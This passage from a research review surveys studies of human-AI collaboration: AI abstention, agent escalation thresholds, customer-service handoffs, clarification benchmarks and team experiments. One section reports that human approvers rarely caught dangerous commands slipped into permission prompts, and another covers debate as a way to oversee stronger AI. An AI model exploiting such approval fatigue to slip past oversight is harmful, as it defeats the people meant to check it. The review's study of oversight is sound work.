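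Clinicians might also have read the abstention as a sign that the AI had found nothing. The researchers tried to prevent this with a quiz question before the AI cases. Clinicians could continue only after confirming that an abstention meant the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They may still have forgotten this by the time they reached a blank score.

Expertise may matter too. The online participants were not far above chance and could improve a lot by looking more carefully, whereas clinicians may already have been doing their best. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, which suggests the benefit isn't limited to beginners, although two people are very little evidence. Among the clinicians, missed treatments rose by about 10 points for physicians, and by about the same amount for physician assistants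 and nurse practitioners, who have less training.

Both teams suggest that an abstention makes a case seem harder, but they use this to explain opposite results. Bondi and colleagues think it made people concentrate and do better. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI), and suggest that slower, more deliberate reasoning may have led to more mistakes. Because this explanation can account for either result, it needs independent evidence, such as the time people spent on each case.

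The two studies may also conflict less than they appear to. Bondi and colleagues reported overall accuracy but not how often people missed an animal or saw one that wasn't there. Their message could have changed the balance between these errors as well. Jabbour and colleagues would also have reported almost no effect if they had given only diagnostic accuracy, which was 66% without AI and 64% with abstentions.

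### Abstaining can change how people treat later advice

The main results from the clinicians exclude the predictions the AI did show, but abstaining can affect how people use those too. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen middle decisions. The other group always received advice. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received the same kind of advice.

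| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The AI's advice was always sound, and it abstained at random, so better advice cannot explain the difference. Abstaining seems to have made self-rated experts more willing to listen to it later. The fall among everyone else was not significant, but the two groups clearly responded differently.

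Much of the difference among the experts arose because those who always received advice took it less often over time. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among experts whose AI sometimes abstained, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people who already have an opinion. The experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but in the researchers' analysis the lower effort accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

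Every question had two good answers. Where the other group's AI abstained, the comparison group's AI recommended the answer that the participant had not chosen. Experts could have found it irritating when the AI argued against a good choice. Wolczynski and colleagues checked for this and found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later. Still, a cleaner comparison would have used ordinary advice on those questions.

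### Predicting what people will do

If people change their behaviour when an AI abstains, researchers can measure the change and allow for it when they choose the thresholds. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did this for fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Online participants judged whether statements were true, given a link to a Google search and an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The researchers used the answers to work out how accurate people are at each level of the AI's estimate.

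The AI should therefore decide a case when its answer is more likely to be right than the answer of a person who sees its estimate. Suppose the AI's estimates are reliable and it gives a statement a 90% chance of being true. Its answer will then be right 90% of the time. If people who see that estimate are right only 85% of the time, because they sometimes overrule it wrongly, the AI should decide. If the estimate is 60% and people who see it are right 70% of the time, the statement should go to a person.

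The method still requires an assumption, but a weaker one than before. People may respond to the AI's estimate in any way, rational or not, as long as their accuracy depends only on the probability they are given and not on how the system chose or worded it. The researchers checked their predictions in a second experiment with five arrangements. In some, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and in others people decided every case. The predicted accuracy of each arrangement was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy.

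The best arrangement let the AI decide on the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, with its estimate for each. Leaving out the estimates worked about as well. People and the AI therefore did better by dividing the statements than either did alone, but gained almost nothing from working on the same statement.

Showing the AI's view of uncertain cases did no harm in the fact-checking experiment, but it reduced accuracy on the wildlife photographs. This may be because the fact-checkers saw a probability, and people can tell from an estimate of 55% that the AI is unsure. A statement like "no animal present" sounds definite even when the AI is close to guessing.

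The fact-checking AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, by combining its predictions with the 2024 participants' behaviour. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model just as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. Under this assumption, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

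## Escalation by AI agents in live services and simulated tasks

When an AI agent passes a task to a person partway through, the person inherits what the agent has already done. In customer service, the agent may have asked for the order number twice, offered the wrong refund and annoyed the customer. Whoever takes over has to read the conversation, find out what went wrong and perhaps undo it. The timing of the handoff therefore matters more than in selective prediction, where nobody has acted on a case before a person sees it. Zhu and Cai review research on AI agents in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) and warn that a takeover button does not prove that people have effective control.

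### When asking is worth the cost

The basic rule is to escalate when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose an error costs 10 and asking a person costs 2. If the agent is 70% likely to be right, acting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it should ask. If it is 90% likely to be right, acting has an expected cost of 1, so it should act. The two options cost the same at 80%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the general formula:

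confidence threshold = 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

They also prove that expected costs rise as an agent's confidence moves further above or below its real accuracy. An agent that overestimates itself by 10 points will act when its true chance of being right is 72%, because it puts the chance at 82%. Acting then has an expected cost of 2.8, compared with 2 for asking.

The rule assumes that the person's answer is always right. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, and those errors also carry a penalty of 10, the total expected penalty for asking is 2 + 1 = 3 and the threshold drops to 70%. The rule also assumes that the penalty for asking is fixed, but it can change from minute to minute during a task.

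### The Alibaba experiment

The largest test of escalation in a live service comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 customer service chats from August 2024, covering the two weeks before Alibaba introduced an AI agent and the 17 days after. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to use the agent and 345 to continue without it.

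The agent used a large language model and could handle only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. Workers in the AI group supervised it on these chats and dealt with all other customers themselves. A chat could pass from the agent to the worker in three ways:

- **Technical escalation.** An algorithm detected that the customer's request had gone beyond what the agent could handle.
- **Emotional escalation.** An algorithm detected that the customer was frustrated or had doubts about the service.
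- **Human-initiated escalation.** The worker took over before either algorithm raised an alert.

After any of these, the worker finished the chat. The researchers measured chat length, customer ratings from 1 to 5, and whether customers came back about the same problem within seven days.

The AI shortened standard chats by 16.8% but lowered customer ratings by 0.412 points. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed the data by day, but a similar rise was significant when they analysed it by hour.

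The AI also affected the 94% of chats that it took no part in. On these chats, workers in the AI group were 1.8% faster and received ratings 0.091 points higher. They switched away from these customers less often, so supervising the AI probably took less attention than handling its chats themselves. Pay may have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on these chats, while their earnings from supervised chats depended on volume. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly. If the researchers had randomised chats instead of workers, they would have missed the benefit to chats without the AI, since every worker would have had some help from it.

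### Results by type of escalation

Wang and colleagues compared the types of escalation by matching 11,069 chats that the agent started with similar chats that control workers handled alone. Workers eventually took over about 65% of the agent's chats.

| What happened | Chats | Duration, as reported | Duration, converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +19.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
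| Emotional escalation | 954 | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Human-initiated escalation | 1,362 | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −64.6% | −48% | no clear change | −0.858 |

The researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and read the results directly as percentages. This is approximately correct only for small changes, so the table also gives the converted figures. After conversion, chats that the agent finished alone took about half as long as the matched chats, whereas the direct reading implies a third as long.

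People handled technical failures well when they took over, but this took extra time. Emotional escalations went worst on every measure, but they were too rare to explain most of the fall in ratings. Weighting the change in rating for each type of chat by its share of all chats gives an average fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. About two thirds of that fall comes from chats in which no person took over. Customers in these chats were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as often as a person would have. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated. If so, better escalation rules would recover only part of the lost satisfaction, unless people took over many chats the agent could finish.

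The figures for each type of escalation are less reliable than the overall effect because Alibaba randomised workers, not which chats escalated. The researchers matched chats on features such as the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. But a chat counts as an emotional escalation only if the customer becomes upset later, and most of the matched chats began in the same way but never went wrong. The 0.928-point fall therefore combines the effects of the agent's mistakes and the handoff with the algorithm's selection of unhappy customers, some of whom would have been unhappy with a person too. The ratings also cover only about one chat in six.

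The researchers also argue that workers put less effort into emotional escalations. After taking over, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other two types, and they were less likely to take the initiative (44% of chats, against about 57%). They showed about as much empathy as in the other types. Wang and colleagues think workers gave up on chats that seemed beyond saving. That may be right, but the difference in messages is small, and there may have been less left to ask by that stage.

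Timing could explain some of the results. Emotional alerts tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already angry, while technical alerts and voluntary takeovers came earlier. The researchers conclude that early intervention is essential. Their data fit this, but an algorithm that detects frustration can't raise an alert until the customer is frustrated, and workers who step in early may choose the chats that look easiest to save. Alibaba could test whether earlier intervention helps by making the algorithm more sensitive in a random subset of chats.

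### How sure models need to be before they act

In a live service, it is hard to know how likely an agent was to be right when it escalated. Simulated tests can control that likelihood. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight language models to predict outcomes such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or whether a lender would approve a loan. The prompts usually included a statistic indicating how accurate a prediction would be. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its answer or escalate to a person.

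The researchers varied the accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time. It was about 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. On the fitted line, two other models would escalate more than half of cases even at 100% accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the prompts did not mention costs. But a company that replaced one model with another could greatly change how much work reached its staff without intending to.

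The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. The table shows how often the models' decisions followed the rule:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs given | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs given | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and costs given | 78.8% | 87.1% |

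Training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then followed the rule almost perfectly, even on film preferences, which its training had not covered.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt supplied the hardest part of the answer, an accuracy statistic that nobody gives an agent in a real task. When the researchers removed the statistic, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number. Its decisions were still right about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% when an error counted as four times as bad as asking. The training had taught the model to apply the rule for weighing errors against asking, but not to judge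 its own chance of being wrong.

### Whether agents notice what they don't know

An agent working on a longer task also has to notice that something is missing. To test this in *HIL-BENCH*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks. Each task has three to five of these gaps, which they call blockers. One database task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without defining "quick". Other tasks contain instructions that contradict each other.

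Agents discover most blockers only as they work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in a database task when it could explore the database, and 11% when it could only read the task.

The agent can put questions to a simulated person. A second language model compares each question with a list of the blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the missing information. Otherwise the reply is always "irrelevant question". The researchers score the questions in two ways:

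- **Precision** is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker.
- **Recall** is the share of the blockers that its questions resolve.

They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers with one question each, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks two questions, each resolving a different blocker, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%, and scores 57%. It would still fail the task, because the researchers designed the tasks so that an agent can pass only by resolving every blocker.

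On the database tasks, four leading models from early 2026 did well when given full information but much worse when they had to ask for it. The first two columns show the share of tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
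| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model passed more than 9.4% of them when it had to ask for missing information, compared with 67% to 85% with full information. The drop looks especially steep because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent that finds each blocker 61% of the time, independently of the others, would find all four in a typical task only about 14% of the time (0.61⁴).

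Models can also be trained to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of blockers it found. Its precision, recall and pass rate all improved, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. Even without the bonus, asking increases the expected total reward if more than a quarter of questions are useful. That threshold depends on the rewards the researchers chose, and a busy manager might want a much higher one. Ask-F1 has a similar limitation, because it gives every blocker the same weight, whether a wrong guess would waste a minute or a week.

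Every task in the benchmark requires the agent to ask questions, because the researchers dropped any that models could often pass without asking. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often agents would interrupt people over tasks that are already clear.

### Several agents and one person

The agents described so far each had a person to themselves, but people now often run several agents at once. If two agents have questions at the same time, one has to wait. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search old records for that information or work on other parts of its task. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working until the answer comes. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

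Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If they contain it with probability p, and one search would then find it with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is:

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that the next search succeeds drops to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so at some point it is better to ask than to search again.

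An agent that asks less often does not necessarily use the person's time better. A purchasing agent that needs to know the latest acceptable delivery date may do best to ask at once if it still has shipping costs to calculate, because it can do that while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it may do better to search past orders first. In one of the researchers' examples, giving the agent one extra task raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent behaves optimally in both cases.

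The model also shows that the best question to answer first can depend on what else is waiting. In another example, the person is always available and there are three tasks:

- Task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records.
- Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance.
- Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can supply the answer.

With only A and B in the queue, the person should answer A first, though this only lowers the total cost from 6.14 to 6.10. When C joins the queue, the person should answer B first (7.36 against 7.65), because A's agent can search in the meantime and will probably succeed, which leaves the person free for C. A system that scores each question separately can't get both cases right, because the better choice between A and B depends on whether C is waiting.

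The cost rule should therefore include any delay to other tasks caused by answering the agent's question. In the earlier example, an error cost 10 and asking cost 2, so the agent should act once it is 80% confident. If answering also delays another task at a cost of 2, asking costs 4 in total, and the agent should act once it is 60% confident.

Wang, Liu and Wang propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below the cost of simple rules such as always asking a person. They also tested it with agents that ran on a recent OpenAI model and had to choose suppliers. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the method's cost was on average 11.2% lower than that of a method that ignored competition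 for the person's attention. That average covers only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely (standard deviation 27.2%). When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the method did no better than always asking.

The model leaves out the central choice in the cost rule, which is whether to act on a guess or wait. Its agents always wait for the right answer, and the records or the person always supply it.

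### What simulated people leave out

The simulated person in HiL-Bench also answers instantly and correctly, and never loses patience however many questions the agent asks. A real colleague might be in a meeting, misread the question or not know the answer. But they might also be more helpful, for example by working out what a vague question meant instead of calling it irrelevant.

Giving the language model that plays the user more freedom creates other problems. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. In 78% of their answers to the agents' questions, the simulated users added details that were not in the task, and in 9% they contradicted it. Attempts with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others, so an agent can score badly even after asking a sensible question. However, 53% of the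 agents' 609 questions concerned something the user had already specified, and only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out.

Simulated people also don't get tired of being asked for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can ask for permission before each action. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

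Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. Even so, a person who stops 5% of errors adds very little. In the earlier example, an agent that is 70% likely to be right has an expected loss of 3 from errors. Asking such a person would reduce that loss by 0.15 but add a loss of 2.

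People may pay more attention when an agent asks about a larger decision. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The difference doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, since most permission requests are probably harmless and people can have many reasons to want a different plan.

### Logs from coding agents

Records of real use, mostly from programming, show how often agents ask questions and how often people step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step, so they seem to have moved from checking everything in advance to watching and stepping in.

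Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), but some did so because they already had what they needed (7%), so an interruption doesn't always mean that the agent should have asked.

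*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in independent data, almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages.

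Baumann and colleagues note that their figure for how often the agent asks for clarification is much lower than Anthropic's. The two groups of users differ, and the studies may count different things as a request for clarification. Both studies used language models for much of the classification. The volunteers in *SWE-chat* all work on public projects. *AgentLogs* (2026), which introduces another collection of agent logs, points out that *SWE-chat*'s data collection favours successful sessions.

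Some corrections probably reflect a question the agent should have asked, but others are an ordinary part of working together, because people often don't know what they want until they see a first attempt. Researchers can't separate the two from logs alone, so the gap between 3% and 46% doesn't establish that the agent should ask far more often. To find out, they could have an agent ask about randomly chosen uncertainties and guess at the rest, then compare how much work users had to redo and how much time they spent answering.

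## Experiments on collaboration over many rounds

To study multi-round collaboration, researchers usually set an open task, such as inventing a product or deciding what to do about a sudden headache. They score the final answer or proposal and log every turn. They can then code the log, sorting messages or whole conversations into categories, to find where the joint work went well or badly. The researchers randomly assign participants to different ways of working, unlike in studies that use logs of programmers at work.

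### Medical questions from the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people work out what medical problem they have, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 UK adults to play patients described to them, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

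The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most meant internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
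|---|---|---|---|
| In the answer of the AI alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Synergy was therefore about −60 percentage points. Augmentation was also negative, at roughly −13 points, because the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot.

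On average, the figures fell by about 26 points from the first row to the second, and by at least another 34 from the second to the third, so the larger drop came after the AI had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the AI's suggestions.

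Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and case, to find out why information got lost. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the AI could usefully reply. The models also made mistakes, such as writing mostly about a minor detail ("Saudi Arabia"). Thirty conversations are too few to measure how common each problem is.

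The 60-point gap probably overstates how much accuracy is lost when people have to talk to the AI. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. List length could not affect scores for the course of action, because only one choice was right. On this measure, the models alone scored 56.3% and participants using them scored under 44.2%, a gap of about 12 points. Participants with a chatbot did about as well here as the control group.

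The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. It is unclear whether better questions would help much, since more than half of the loss occurred after the right condition had come up.

### Simulated patients

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers often test chatbots on exam questions or on simulated users instead. Bean and colleagues tried both methods on the same cases. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while participants using it scored below 20%.

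In the simulation, a language model played the patient. It read the case, consulted one of the three chatbots and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The simulation included 300 of these conversations.

| | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the best course of action | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

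The simulated patients did better than people but named relevant conditions much less often than the models did alone. Some information therefore gets lost even when two language models talk to each other, and human carelessness can't fully explain the results with real participants.

The simulation was too optimistic, and it mostly failed to identify the cases that people find hard, which could have made it useful anyway. On cases where simulated patients were 10 points more accurate, real participants were only 2 to 3 points more accurate at choosing a course of action, and no more accurate at naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten cases per model. The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the ten attempts were either all right or all wrong about the course of action.

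### Why cause is hard to isolate

In most advice experiments, researchers decide exactly what the AI tells each participant. In a conversation, each message depends on the ones before it, so a small difference early on can change the rest. Two participants in the same condition of Bean and colleagues' experiment sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

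Random assignment allows a fair comparison between groups because it happens before the conversations begin, but it does not make conversations within a group comparable. If long conversations end in worse answers, the extra messages may have confused people, or people may have kept going because their case was hard. Researchers also can't treat messages from the same person as independent data points, so a study in which 50 people each send 20 messages has only 50 independent conversations.

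Another problem is that people choose how much to use the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 300 users of TalkLife, a platform where people offer each other emotional support. Each participant wrote replies to ten posts, and a randomly chosen group could ask an AI to suggest more empathic wording. This group's replies averaged 1.77 out of 6 on an automated measure of empathy, compared with 1.48 for the control group.

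About 22% of the people who could consult the AI never did, while 16% consulted it on every post. Those who never did scored 1.13, and Sharma and colleagues suggest the AI might have helped them. But these participants scored well below the control group, who had no AI either, so they were probably less skilled or less interested to begin with.

Comparing users of the AI with non-users would therefore exaggerate its effect. The scores above imply a difference of about 0.8 points between them. Random assignment provides a better estimate. If the offer of help made no difference to people who ignored it, the entire gap between the two assigned groups must come from those who accepted it:

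effect on users = gap between the assigned groups / share who used the AI = 0.29 / 0.78 ≈ 0.37

This is less than half of the naive figure. The calculation is approximate because Sharma and colleagues excluded 23 of the 139 participants with AI from these shares.

### Randomising who leads

Researchers can also build the division of labour into the software and randomise that. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. They randomly assigned them to five conditions, four of which used the language model GPT-4.1:

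- **Model-led.** Participants wrote an idea of up to ten words, the AI rewrote and expanded it, and they could edit the result.
- **Suggestions.** The AI proposed three alternatives to the participant's idea and then three ways to develop it. Participants did the writing.
- **Questions.** The AI used analogies from other fields to prompt alternative ideas, then asked questions about the one that the participant chose.
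- **Ordinary chat.** Participants could use the AI however they liked.
- **No AI.**

Four experts from the innovation department of a car manufacturer rated how original and useful each idea was. The researchers measured diversity with software that turns each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far each idea was from the average of the others in its condition. Participants rated their sense of ownership and their mental effort.

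| Condition | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only the model-led and question conditions clearly improved quality, by 0.55 and 0.36 standard deviations. People with an ordinary chatbot did no better than people without AI, which suggests that access to a capable model is not enough to improve quality on this kind of task. The model-led condition took the least effort but produced the most similar ideas. Ideas in the question condition were more varied, and participants felt the ideas were more their own, though less so than people who worked without AI.

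The logs help explain these differences. Maier and colleagues coded 20 conversations from each AI condition for how much the participant added. In the model-led condition, 90% simply accepted the AI's version. The high quality of these ideas is therefore close to what the AI would achieve alone from a ten-word prompt, although the study did not test the AI alone. In the question condition, all 20 participants developed their idea substantially or added something new. People who added more had more distinctive ideas (a correlation of 0.28), but not clearly better ones.

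The conditions differed in more than who led. Only the model-led group had a ten-word limit, and it had one round with the AI while the suggestion and question groups had several. Maier and colleagues addressed these differences in a second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for university students. Everyone had the same word limit, and a new condition let the AI lead over several rounds. The question condition and both model-led conditions again improved quality.

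Ideas from the single rewrite were again less diverse than those from the question condition, but ideas from the longer model-led version were not clearly less diverse. Some of the sameness in the first experiment may therefore have come from having only one round. More rounds did not strengthen people's sense of ownership. Compared with the question condition, ownership was 0.49 standard deviations lower with a single rewrite and 1.33 lower when the AI led over several rounds.

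Other results changed with the task or the measure. Suggestions showed no clear advantage in the first experiment, but led to more diverse ideas than either model-led version in the second. Student raters rated the single-rewrite ideas higher in quality than ideas produced without AI, but were no more willing to buy the products (2.24 against 2.34). The question condition combined questions with analogies, and neither experiment tested the two separately.

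### Restricting the moves

Another way to isolate a cause is to limit what each party can do. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tested whether people care how help arrives, apart from how good it is, in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*. Their 66 participants solved sliding-block puzzles with help from an algorithm that always finds the shortest solution. In one condition, participants pressed a button to get help. In the other, help arrived automatically after they had been idle for a period they had chosen beforehand. They started each puzzle with $3 and lost money for every second that passed and every move the AI made, so they had a reason not to ask for help constantly.

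Performance was similar in both conditions, but participants viewed the AI more favourably when help came automatically. Both conditions used the same algorithm, so better advice can't explain the preference. The drawback of this control is that participants couldn't discuss the puzzle with the AI, ask it to explain a move or persuade it to try something else.

To study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, researchers instead give the AI a fixed role and have a person judge after several rounds of argument. In a debate, two AIs defend opposing answers. In consultancy, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, a single adviser defends an assigned answer that is right only half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites several experiments in which judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment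 of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same when people judged claims about COVID-19. But consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because few people would choose an assistant that defends a wrong answer half the time. The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be chance (p = 1.0), so there is little evidence that the benefit carried over.

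### AI in product teams

The participants in the experiments so far all worked alone with the AI, but many people work in teams. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In a one-day online workshop in mid-2024, participants developed proposals for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The company promised to show the best proposals to the heads of the business units.

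Experts who did not know the conditions rated the 550 proposals. The table shows average quality in standard deviations above that of people working alone without AI:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gain from a second person | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

One person with AI did at least as well as two without it. The effect of AI on pairs was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). A second person seems to have added much less when AI was available, which would matter to a company staffing its projects. However, the gain from a second person was about 0.23 smaller with AI than without it, and the reported standard errors imply a standard error of roughly 0.17 for that difference, so it could be due to chance even with 791 participants.

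Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Employees who did not normally develop products gained 0.32 standard deviations from working alone with AI, but only 0.02 from working in a pair without it.

Scoring the work at several stages can show where the AI helped. Participants had to write exactly five ideas, then choose one to develop. AI improved the average quality of the five. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random choice. The ideas chosen with AI were still better overall, because the options were better. Scoring only the final work would have shown this net gain but not the possible weakness in choosing.

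The size of the gain is harder to interpret. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and nearly 890 with it, and raters may have been impressed by the extra detail as well as by the ideas. The groups with AI also had an hour of training in how to use it, so the results combine the effects of the tool and the training. Nobody scored proposals written by the AI alone, so the experiment can't measure synergy.

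### Testing people after the AI is gone

If people learn from working with an AI, or come to depend on it, the quality of the joint product won't reveal this. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school both during and after AI use. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, sets out the design. There were four 90-minute maths sessions, each with three parts:

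1. **Lesson.** A teacher reviewed a topic in the usual way.
2. **Practice.** Pupils solved problems with their books and notes. Some classes also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others had a tutor version. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and told it to offer hints without giving away the answer.
3. **Exam.** Pupils solved very similar problems without books or AI.

The researchers randomised whole classes. The table shows the control group's average scores, with the estimated effect of each chatbot added:

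| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
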